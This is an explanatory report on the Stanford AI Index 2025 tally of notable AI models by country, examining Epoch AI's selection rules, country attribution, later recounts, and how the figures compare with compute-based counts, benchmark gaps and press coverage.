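# The AI Index 2025 Count of Notable AI Models by Country

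## What the 2025 AI Index reported

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported in its research and development chapter that institutions in the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. The count covers only models that a research group had picked out as influential, a small part of all the models that companies and universities trained that year.

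The AI Index is an annual compilation of data on artificial intelligence, with chapters on research, technical performance, the economy, policy, education and public opinion. It began in 2017 and is based at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The 2025 edition came out on 7 April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025). A steering committee of academics and people from industry leads the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page currently lists among the committee's members Ray Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

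The Stanford team took its list of models from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that started in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering data on hundreds of machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers set up a permanent organisation after their 2022 paper on trends in computing power found an audience. Epoch's staff decide which models belong in the database and which to label "notable". The AI Index team copied the database on 17 March 2025 and drew its charts from that copy.

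The two groups also worked together on other parts of the 2025 edition, including its estimates of what models cost to train and use. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists the AI Index among its 2024/25 collaborations. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, all developers whose models Epoch's staff have to judge. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, and the organisation says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners.

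### The terms behind the count

Stanford HAI uses "model" to mean a collection of parameters, which are numerical values set during training that determine how the model interprets an input and what it predicts. An AI system is a program or product that people use. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on models such as GPT-4. The Index counts models, so a company with a single famous product can appear in the count several times.

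A notable model is one that Epoch's staff have marked as particularly influential, for instance because it advanced the state of the art or drew many citations. Stanford HAI's examples are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which are general-purpose models, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which only solves olympiad-style geometry problems. Of the 61 notable models of 2024, developers kept ten unreleased and offered 20 through an API, which lets other people's software send queries to a model.

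Notable models are easy to confuse with foundation models, a term that comes up just as often in discussions of national AI strength. Stanford HAI's *What are Foundation Models?* defines a foundation model as a large model, trained on broad and varied data, that developers can adapt to many different tasks. AlphaGeometry would not qualify. For 2023, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2024), a chapter of the previous edition, reported 149 foundation models and 87 notable models from industry, academia and collaborations between the two. The 149 figure, apparently left over from the year before, also appears in the online summary of the 2025 chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025). It is under a heading about Chinese research publications, just above the notable-model counts of 40, 15 and three, so a hurried reader could mistake it for the total from which those counts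 come.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, while GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10^25, roughly 80 million times as many. These estimates exclude test runs done before the final training run. The country tally counts each notable model once, regardless of its training compute.

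Researchers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks. MMLU, a popular benchmark for language models, covers a wide range of academic subjects, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 64.8% on it. A benchmark result can help a model qualify as notable. Benchmarks also let researchers compare the quality of models, which a count does not. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported that the best Chinese models had almost caught up with the American ones on several benchmarks by the end of 2024.

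### Countries

Seven countries appear in the chart for 2024:

| Country | Notable models |
|---|---|
| United States | 40 |
| China | 15 |
| France | 3 |
| Canada | 1 |
| Israel | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 |

These counts add up to 62, one more than the 61 models in the same chapter's other charts, because a model whose authors work at institutions in two countries counts once for each. At least one 2024 model must have such authors. There could be more, since the chart covers only some countries and may leave out one or two that produced a model. Institutions in the United States contributed to about 66% of the 61 models, those in China to 25% and those in Europe to 5%.

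The three models counted for Europe are the same three counted for France. Stanford HAI defines Europe using a United Nations list of countries, which includes Britain as well as the European Union. Germany, Britain and the rest of Europe therefore had no models in the count, except as partners in French ones. Britain's zero is surprising because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Stanford HAI did not credit Britain with any models DeepMind contributed to the year's total.

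Mistral AI almost certainly made all three French models. No chart matches companies with countries, but Mistral is French, and the organisation chart lists three Mistral models, the same as France's total. One of them was Mistral Large 2, which appears by name among the notable models in other charts.

Europe's place in the headline comparison therefore depended on a single start-up, Mistral, which was less than two years old and valued at almost €6 billion when Fortune (2025) profiled it in January 2025. One more notable model from Mistral would have raised Europe's total from three to four. Without Mistral, Europe would have had none, compared with 40 for the United States and 15 for China.

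### Sectors and organisations

Companies working without outside partners made 55 of the 61 models, or 90.2%. Five came from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from a collaboration between industry and government. Epoch counts state-affiliated institutes, such as Britain's Alan Turing Institute, as government. No models came from universities working alone or from research collectives, Epoch's term for nonprofit research organisations such as the Allen Institute for AI.

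The AI Index counted no notable models from academia in 2024, but Stanford HAI cautions that universities may well have produced some that Epoch had not yet identified, and that academic papers can take years to gain recognition. (The footnote gives the year as 2023, evidently a slip for 2024.) The previous edition had 15 models from academia alone for 2023, and a fall from 15 to zero in one year is unlikely to reflect a change in what universities do. Citations are one way a model can qualify as notable, and a paper from late 2024 had only a few months to collect any before the AI Index team copied the data. Industry's lead is much better established. Companies overtook universities around 2014, and their share has risen steadily since.

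The figures for individual organisations contain an error, because the chapter's text and chart disagree. The text lists the top contributors in 2024 as OpenAI with seven models, Google with six and Alibaba with four. The chart beside it shows Google and OpenAI with seven each and Alibaba with six. A summary of the same data on Voronoi, a data graphics site, gives the same numbers as the chart.

| Organisation | Chart | Text |
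|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 4 |
| Google, 2014–24 | 187 | 186 |

The most likely explanation is that the text was written from an earlier copy of the data than the chart. Google's figures for 2024 and for the whole decade are each one higher in the chart, which would happen if Epoch had added one Google model in the meantime. Elsewhere in the chapter, the number of models trained on Nvidia's A100 chip is 64 in the text and 65 in the chart. This explanation is a guess, and the chart is the safer source. The mismatch does not affect the headline result, since the text and chart agree on 40 models for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe.

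Apple, Meta and Nvidia follow the top three in the chart with four models each, and Anthropic and Mistral have three each. ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent, Zhipu AI, the American company Writer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley have two each. The two universities' models must all belong to the five collaborations with industry, because no other category for 2024 involved academia.

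A few organisations accounted for much of each country's total. Google and OpenAI together had 14 models, about a third of the American total. Alibaba had six of China's 15. Adding ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu brings the Chinese figure to 14, provided that no two of the five shared a model, which leaves one model for the rest of the country's AI industry. If one large company had published two or three more or fewer models, China's count would have changed noticeably, while the American count would have changed much less proportionally.

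### Fewer models than the year before

The AI Index 2025 reported 61 notable models for 2024, down from the 105 for 2023 shown in its chart of how developers released their models. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain all had fewer notable models than a year earlier.

Stanford HAI says the cause is hard to determine but offers some possibilities: training runs have become very large, the technology has grown more complex, and new approaches to building models are harder to find. These would all be real changes in the field, and they are plausible explanations for the most expensive models, which only a few companies can afford to train. They do less to explain why small academic models disappeared from the list. Part of the decline was due to the timing of the count, since the equivalent chart in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the following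 edition, shows 98 models for 2024.

Epoch's staff choose the models in the 2025 edition by hand. Stanford HAI concedes that some may be missing but maintains that the data can still reveal trends "in relative terms". If so, the exact figure of 40 matters less than how it compares with 15 and three. Those ratios would hold if a longer list raised every country's total in about the same proportion. But Stanford HAI also warns that Epoch may overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage, which would distort the ratios as well as the totals. A lead of 40 to three could remain even after many omissions were corrected, but Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have one model each, so adding one overlooked release would double any of their totals. Stanford HAI asks readers who know of a missing model to get in touch.

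## How models were selected, assigned to countries and recounted

A model counted toward a country's total in the 2025 AI Index only if Epoch's staff had found it, admitted it to their database and marked it as notable by 17 March 2025, when the Stanford team copied the data. The model was then assigned to a country. Most of these steps involved some judgement, and Epoch has since changed its rules.

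### Finding the models

Epoch AI's staff built the database from literature reviews, histories of AI, the most cited papers at leading conferences and older datasets. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last revised in early 2024, describes the list as non-exhaustive and includes an offer to pay people who identify missing systems. At that time, Epoch often found new models through news coverage or the bibliographies of other papers. Epoch says it now runs a weekly automated Google search for new releases, and staff add others by hand.

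According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the rules as of June 2026, staff aim to add the most prominent models within days of release, but less prominent ones may take months. An obscure model released in December 2024 could easily have been missing from the March copy.

To enter Epoch AI's database, a model needs only to have reliable documentation, learn from data and have actually been trained. Where a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch prefers the version that used the most computing power, so releasing extra sizes does not usually raise a company's total. Most models in the database do not count towards a country's total because they are not labelled notable. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, shows a notability criterion for only 1,128 of 3,731 models.

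### What makes a model notable

A model needs to meet only one criterion. The list has grown since 2024, and the citation threshold has risen fivefold:

| Criterion | 2024 guide | June 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest |
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| History | Historical relevance | Historical significance equivalent to the other criteria |
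| Use | Significant use, with no figure given | Over one million monthly active users |
| Training cost | Not listed | Over $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
| Staff discretion | Not listed | As notable as models that meet the other criteria |

The state-of-the-art test takes the most work to apply. Under the 2026 rules, Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions in total from three or more research groups, or publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, they counted GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, as state of the art because of how it compared with other models on a weather database. They can also choose to count a model that is unusually cheap for its performance, even if it holds no record.

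Unlike the other criteria, the cost criterion is one a developer can meet by spending enough money. An expensive language model qualifies even if it sets no benchmark records and has few users. This probably helps companies that are spending heavily to catch up with the leaders, including some in China and South Korea. It does little for universities, which would still need a benchmark record, many citations or a favourable decision by Epoch's staff.

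### The criteria in force in March 2025

Epoch has not published the date of the change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, none of which mentions the notability criteria. The database's FAQ gave the threshold as 1,000 citations in January 2025, two months before the snapshot. This evidence is limited because the FAQ still gave the same figure in November 2026, months after the rules page listed 5,000. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use foundation models, used a copy of the database covering models up to 2024. It also describes a 1,000-citation threshold, along with "certain subjective criteria for newer models", which may have been an early form of staff discretion.

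The AI Index's own totals also indicate that Epoch probably applied the 1,000-citation rule in March 2025 and raised the threshold within the following eleven months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026, gives lower totals than the 2025 edition for every year from 2016 to 2020. The total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37. Google's cumulative total since 2014 rose from 187 to 191, but the later figure includes 12 models from 2025, so at least eight older ones must have dropped out of the count. A higher citation threshold would have this effect, because models that had qualified with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations would no longer count as notable unless they met another criterion.

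The citation threshold hardly matters for models from 2024, since few papers that new could have gathered even 1,000 citations by March 2025. The cost criterion matters much more, but it is unclear when Epoch AI began using it. It appears in a September 2025 copy of Epoch's *Data on AI Models*, but Epoch may have adopted it some time earlier. Stanford HAI's description of the criteria does not settle the date, because it omits training cost in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though Epoch had certainly adopted the cost criterion by the second snapshot.

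### Who gets noticed

When journalists write about a developer, other researchers cite its papers and its models appear on well-known benchmarks, those models enter the database sooner and the evidence that they are notable is easier to find. Epoch's coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018 and is probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation. A country that was strong in speech technology could therefore have a lower count than its work deserved.

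Epoch AI used the full database rather than only the notable models when it analyzed Chinese training compute with data from January 2025, because Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically". Of the 2,233 models in the database with enough information to use, 485 were developed in China.

Epoch's remark could mean that Chinese developers set fewer records, in which case the notable count reflects a real difference, or that Epoch's staff knew less about what those developers had achieved. Epoch acknowledges that its team has more trouble finding models through Chinese-language documents and websites, and that its coverage of China may still be worse despite a focused effort to improve it. It believes the problem is limited for frontier models, meaning those trained with the most compute, but the notable count also includes many smaller models.

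### Assigning a model to a country

The AI Index credits a model to every country where an author of the original paper works at a local institution. A country with a single author on a paper gets as much credit as a country with fifty. For authors at international organisations, Stanford HAI uses the country where the organisation is headquartered unless the paper gives a more specific location.

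Epoch's database has its own country field, based on organisations instead of authors. It lists the country or countries associated with a model's developers and uses "Multinational" for organisations associated with more than one country. This can lead to different results. For example, if an American company published a model with several authors from its Toronto office, the author rule would credit both the United States and Canada, while a rule based on the company's headquarters would credit only the United States.

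The country totals for 2024 add up to 62, one more than the 61 models counted. Double counting was much more common in the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Its totals for the ten countries shown for 2023 add up to 109, but its chart by sector has only 89 models. Universities contributed to at least 36 of those 89 models, and academics often write papers with colleagues abroad. In the 2025 edition, universities contributed to only five of the 61 models for 2024.

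The small amount of double counting for 2024 is a reason to doubt that the Stanford team looked up every author. Large AI companies have offices in many countries, so strict use of the author rule would probably have produced more than one or two overlaps. Some models also have no listed authors, and Epoch's author field is empty for 27% of its database. In those cases someone must have assigned the country another way, most likely by the company's location.

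Britain's count of zero is a good test of this, because Google DeepMind is based in London. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google in its totals for organisations but does not explain how it treated DeepMind in its totals for countries. Google had seven notable models in 2024. Under the author rule, a single London-based author on any of them should have given Britain an entry.

The most likely explanation is that Google's models, including DeepMind's, counted as American because Google has its headquarters in the United States. Epoch may instead have labelled DeepMind "Multinational", which would have dropped its models from the country chart, but this fits the arithmetic less well. If all seven Google models had dropped out, the remaining 54 would have needed at least eight overlaps to reach 62, but that year had only six collaborations between companies and other kinds of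 institution.

Epoch seems to have treated Britain inconsistently in its own work. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a separate count based on training compute, credited Britain with six models. A later version, Epoch AI's *large scale models by country*, credits it with 42. The increase is so large that Epoch may have moved DeepMind's models to Britain, but Epoch does not give a reason. The AI Index did not make a similar change. Its 2026 edition lists one British model for 2025, a year in which Google had 12.

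### The same year, counted again

Epoch keeps adding older models, and it sometimes changes which ones are notable. The total for a given year therefore depends on the edition:

| Models from | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

The total for 2024 grew by 37 models, or about 61%, between March 2025 and February 2026. Many of the additions were probably discovered late, and others may be due to the new cost criterion. The totals alone do not show how many models were added for each reason.

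Stanford HAI warns in each edition that its yearly totals may not match those published earlier, but it does not print revised country figures for 2024. The 2026 chart of country totals over time gives numbers only for 2025: 50 for the United States, 30 for China and two for Europe.

Minimums for the missing figures can still be worked out. Stanford HAI says in the 2026 edition that the number of new models declined in all major geographic areas between 2024 and 2025. If so, the revised 2024 figures must be at least 51 for the United States and at least 31 for China, compared with 40 and 15 in the 2025 edition. China's 2024 total must therefore have more than doubled through recounting alone.

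If Stanford HAI's statement about the decline is correct, the recount also changed the ratio of American to Chinese models. The 2025 edition counted 2.7 American models for each Chinese one. If China had at least 31 of the 98 models in the revised count, the United States had at most 67, apart from any the two countries produced jointly, and the ratio was no more than about 2.2 to one. The ratio could have stayed at 2.7 only if the two countries had jointly produced 16 or more models, which is very unlikely.

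### Comparing one edition with another

The easiest way to follow the count over time is to take the headline figures from each edition and put them side by side:

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| United States | 61 | 40 | 50 |
| China | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Europe | 25 | 3 | 2 |

According to Stanford HAI, both the American and Chinese totals fell in 2025. These figures appear to show the American total rising by a quarter and the Chinese total doubling because they compare an early count of 2024 with a count of 2025 from a database that had since gained dozens of models from 2024. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) concluded from them that China's count had "doubled from 15 the previous year" while America's "grew more modestly".

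Comparing first counts might be fairer than comparing a fresh count with one that has had an extra year to grow. The Stanford team made both copies within three months of the end of the year, so each would have missed late discoveries. The 2026 edition instead compares a fresh count of 95 models with an older count of 98, and the small decline could disappear once Epoch finds more models from 2025. But comparing first counts only works if Epoch searched equally well and used the same criteria both times, and the criteria almost certainly changed between the two copies.

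Counts from the 2024 and 2025 editions are similarly hard to compare. The 2024 edition listed 15 Chinese models for 2023, and the 2025 edition listed 15 for 2024. But Stanford HAI also reported in the 2025 edition that China released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023, so the revised Chinese figure for 2023 must have been at least 16. A Fudan University commentary nevertheless compared the 2024 edition's figures for 2023 (61 models from the United States and 15 from China) with the 2025 edition's figures for 2024 (40 and 15) as part of its case that the gap between the two countries had narrowed.

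Europe had fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI, but the headline figures are a poor guide to how many fewer. The 2024 edition counted 21 models for the European Union and four for Britain. The 2025 edition counted three for the whole of Europe, so the combined 25 is a closer match than the EU's 21. Much of the drop may be due to the removal of academic papers from the newer count, since those papers often have authors in several countries.

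### South Korea's missing models

South Korea was absent from the 2024 edition's country chart. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) reported this as a count of zero and called it humiliating. The chart showed only ten countries, and the last had two models, so a country with one might not have appeared. Stanford HAI warned in a footnote that its separate data on foundation models might underreport South Korea and China.

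The 2025 edition counted one model each for South Korea, Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia, which tied for fourth place. South Korea's was Exaone 3.5, which LG AI Research released in December 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025). The 2026 edition counted five South Korean models. The country's science ministry announced on 14 April 2026 that South Korea had moved up to third place, DigitalToday (2026) reported.

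Nine days later the ministry announced that the count had omitted some models and that Stanford would raise it to eight. The ministry had asked Stanford to recheck the South Korean models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). DigitalToday listed four models from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. Five of the eight came from a government programme to develop South Korean foundation models.

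The 2026 edition had already credited LG with four models. If they were the same four, only one of the original five came from the other companies, and the three omitted models all came from the government's programme. These were large, publicly backed projects in a country with an active technology press, but Epoch's staff had still missed them or not marked them as notable by February 2026. Smaller developers in countries with less international coverage are presumably easier to overlook.

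Adding three models raised South Korea's total for 2025 by 60%, while the same addition would have raised the American total by 6%. The correction happened because a ministry that was following the ranking closely noticed the omissions and asked for a check. Countries whose governments pay less attention to the AI Index may also have missing models that nobody has reported.

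## What other measures of national AI strength show

Organisations in China and the United States have also counted AI models using other criteria, and China matches or leads the United States in some of those counts. American models lead on benchmarks, usually by a few months.

### China's list of 1,509 large models

A much larger count appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after the AI Index came out. China had released 1,509 of the 3,755 large models worldwide, or 40%, according to CGTN's *China tops global AI model count with over 1,500 large models released* (2025). In the AI Index, China had 25% of the notable models of 2024.

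CGTN, a state broadcaster, attributes the model count to information presented at the conference. It cites the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, only for other figures, though the count may also have come from CAICT. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) has the same numbers, taken from the state news agency Xinhua. Neither outlet explains what qualifies as a large model, so readers cannot tell whether there is a minimum size or whether new versions of a model are counted separately.

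Neither outlet mentions any equivalent of Epoch's notability test. If a company trains one general-purpose model and adapts it for banks, hospitals and factories, an inventory might list four models where the AI Index would list one at most. The Shanghai list is also cumulative, so Chinese models released in 2023 would stay in its total but add nothing to the AI Index's total for 2024. A country where hundreds of companies release modest models can rank first on such a list without having made any of the year's best models.

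The list may also be more complete for China than for other countries. CGTN counts over 5,100 AI companies in China, and China Daily counts over 35,000 worldwide. By those figures, China has about 30 large models for every 100 AI companies, while the rest of the world has seven or eight. Chinese companies may be much more eager to build their own models, but the list's compilers probably also found Chinese models more easily.

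### Models above a compute threshold

Epoch AI's count of large-scale models draws on the same database as the AI Index but selects models by training compute. A model qualifies if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used for GPT-3 in 2020, so nobody has to judge whether it was influential. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that such a training run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It counts 81 of these models by the end of March 2024, including 43 from the United States, 19 from China and six from Britain.

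The data in Epoch AI's chart contradicts its text, which still puts the American share of models at over half and the Chinese share at a quarter. The chart runs to early September 2025 and appears to stack the countries on top of one another, since Britain's line would otherwise represent 453 models. Subtracting each line from the next gives China 169 of the 453, or 37%, and the United States 151, or 33%. Another 63 came from collaborations between countries, but even if all of them had an American partner, the American share would be only 47%. Epoch described the American and Chinese shares in the same words in April and October 2024, when the list was much shorter. Its staff seem to have updated the European figures in the text, to 45 models from the European Union and 42 from Britain, without updating the American and Chinese shares.

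The chart shows only about nine models from Britain alone, so most of the 42 in the text must be joint ones. They are probably from Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch lists under both Britain and the United States in its benchmark data.

| Large-scale models | United States | China | Multinational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by March 2024, first count | 43 | 19 | 3 |
| Released by March 2024, later count | 64 | 65 | 33 |
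| Released in 2024, later count | 60 | 58 | 25 |
| Released by September 2025 | 151 | 169 | 63 |

As Epoch kept searching, its Chinese total for the period up to March 2024 more than tripled, while its American total grew by about half. Rahman and colleagues had already searched Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and found many large models they had never heard of. Late discoveries seem to favour China here, as they did when the AI Index team recounted the notable models of 2024.

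In 2024, American and Chinese developers released almost the same number of large-scale models, about 60 and 58, but the AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China. Even if all the multinational large-scale models were counted as American, the ratio would be about 1.5 to one, compared with 2.7 to one in the AI Index. Most of the American lead in the notable count therefore came from which models Epoch's staff had found and judged notable by March 2025, rather than from a large lead in the number of big training runs.

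This count has its own biases, at least two of which favor China. First, Alibaba releases its models in many sizes. Epoch AI's benchmark data lists five sizes of Qwen3 from April 2025, all above the threshold, and China's total in the large-scale chart rises by about eight within roughly a week of their release. Second, American companies often keep their training details secret. The same benchmark data includes compute estimates for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, all Chinese, but none for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with no estimate cannot enter the count, so some of the best American models are missing.

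The threshold is also low by recent standards. GPT-4o took about 380 times as much compute as a model that barely qualifies, but both count as one model. Computing power is divided much less evenly than the model count. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Readers may also see different country totals from the same data. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) credits a joint model to every country involved, as the AI Index does.

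Even so, China's 37% share of large-scale models is close to its 40% share of the Shanghai list, so the Shanghai ranking is unlikely to have come only from a loose definition or a one-sided search. China seems to have produced about as many large models as the United States.

### Foundation models

The United States had a much larger lead in the foundation-model count in the 2024 edition of the AI Index. Of the 149 foundation models released in 2023, 109 were American and 20 were Chinese, or more than five to one. The ratio for notable models in the same edition was about four to one.

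Epoch's later data suggests that the count of 20 Chinese foundation models was far too low, as Stanford HAI had warned it might be. Epoch's chart adds about 45 Chinese large-scale models during 2023 and fewer than 40 American ones. Nearly all large-scale models are language models (198 of 221 in Epoch AI's October 2024 version), and most language models of that size would count as foundation models. The foundation-model count puts the United States ahead, as the 40-to-15 count does, but it adds little support because it probably missed more than half of the Chinese models.

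### Benchmark gaps at the end of 2024

The benchmark results that Stanford HAI summed up as "near parity" put Chinese models much closer to American ones than the count does. The 2025 edition gives the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model on four tests, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
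| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 31.6 | 3.7 |

"Near parity" is a fair description of MMLU and MATH, and perhaps of HumanEval. On MMMU the American lead was still eight points.

The gap in benchmark scores can be small while the gap in model counts is large, because the score gap compares only each country's best model. If DeepSeek releases a model that matches the best American one, the score gap disappears, but China's count rises by only one. The other 39 American models don't affect the score gap.

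The scores probably make the two countries look closer than they were. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a gap can shrink because the test has become too easy for the leading models. Developers can also prepare for tests whose questions are public, such as MMLU and HumanEval. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The analysis did not compare countries, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so public benchmarks probably understate how far behind they are.

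Models with nearly equal scores can also have been released months apart. The consultancy SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, counting the best result of the period on each test as 100. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, but DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI first released GPT-4o.

### The lag in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Because harder tests can be added to the index, its scores are less likely to hit a ceiling than MMLU scores are. Epoch AI used it to estimate how far Chinese models were behind American ones from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, Epoch's staff took the highest score any Chinese model had reached and calculated how long ago the best American score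 had last been at or below that level. They treated scores within one point as equal.

On average, Chinese models were seven months behind US models. The largest gap was the 14 months between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. The smallest gap was four months.

The estimate is sensitive to small differences in score. At the end of 2025, Epoch had not recorded any Chinese model passing OpenAI's o3, which was released that April. But o3 scored 146.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with an error range of about 140 to 153 for Qwen3-Max. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, Epoch would have counted the two as equal under its rule, and the measured lag would probably have been two or three months shorter.

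According to Epoch, American developers made every leading model since 2023. But its data credits Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest ECI score at 154.0, to both the United States and Britain. As in the AI Index, Britain's standing depends on how Google DeepMind is counted. The ECI and the AI Index agree more closely on the rest of Europe. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored about 135, while Qwen3, released a week earlier, scored 139 and o3 scored 147.

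The ECI and the AI Index both rank the United States first, China second and France further back, but the ECI measures how capable models are, while the AI Index counts notable models. China could be seven months behind in capability whether the United States had 40 models to China's 15 or the two countries had equal numbers, as the large-scale count shows.

### Estimates from late 2026

More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, wherever their developers are based. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.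 The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, China was about three months ahead of the United States. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Kimi's 93 days can serve as a rough estimate of China's lag, since the closed model it trailed was American, but the estimate depends on the starting date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's API from 23 October. Counting from that date, China was 52 days behind. The estimate also depends on the index. On another Artificial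 Analysis score that Willison cites, Kimi had 55 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap between open and closed models was a less accurate measure of the gap between countries in earlier years, when American companies made some of the best open-weight models. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024. This helps explain why the average lag for open-weight models was about three months in an October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, less than half the average lag for Chinese models. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months, or eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

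Open-weight models are further behind in some specialised skills, such as cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

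## How the count was used in debates about the US, China and Europe

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) presents the count alongside a comparison of quality. Its fourth main takeaway is that the United States leads "in quantity" and that Chinese models have rapidly closed "the quality gap". Most people who later used the figures stressed one of these two points.

The same takeaway calls the 40 American models "top AI models", a stronger claim than "notable", since a model can be notable without being among the best.

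Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a summary for policymakers, put more weight on China. It listed the 40 models as one of three American strengths, along with highly cited research and private investment, under a heading that described Chinese competition as "intensifying". Its chart of notable models runs from 2003 to 2024, so readers could see that the counts of 40, 15 and three were for a single year, a detail that some later users left out.

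Russell Wald, Stanford HAI's executive director, presented the 2025 edition in Singapore that July. The edited transcript of his presentation in Fortune's *AI keeps getting more powerful, making it harder to judge how smart* (2025) does not include the country count. Wald said that the United States still led but the gap was narrowing, and that he did not want to encourage talk of an arms race. He also predicted that China would pass the United States in model performance within a year if the trend continued. His prediction was roughly half right, since Stanford's next edition found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026).

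### Press coverage in April 2025

News outlets reported the same figures under different headlines. Bloomberg Law's *US Dominates With AI Models, But China Advancing, Report Shows* (2025) opened with the American lead and gave the count as evidence for it. Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) also gave the count, but based its headline on the benchmark results. It added that China led in publications and patents, while American private investment was nearly 12 times China's.

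The two headlines are compatible, since a lead can be large and shrinking at once. But the count supports only Bloomberg's, because Axios gave the number of models for a single year, which cannot show whether the lead is shrinking.

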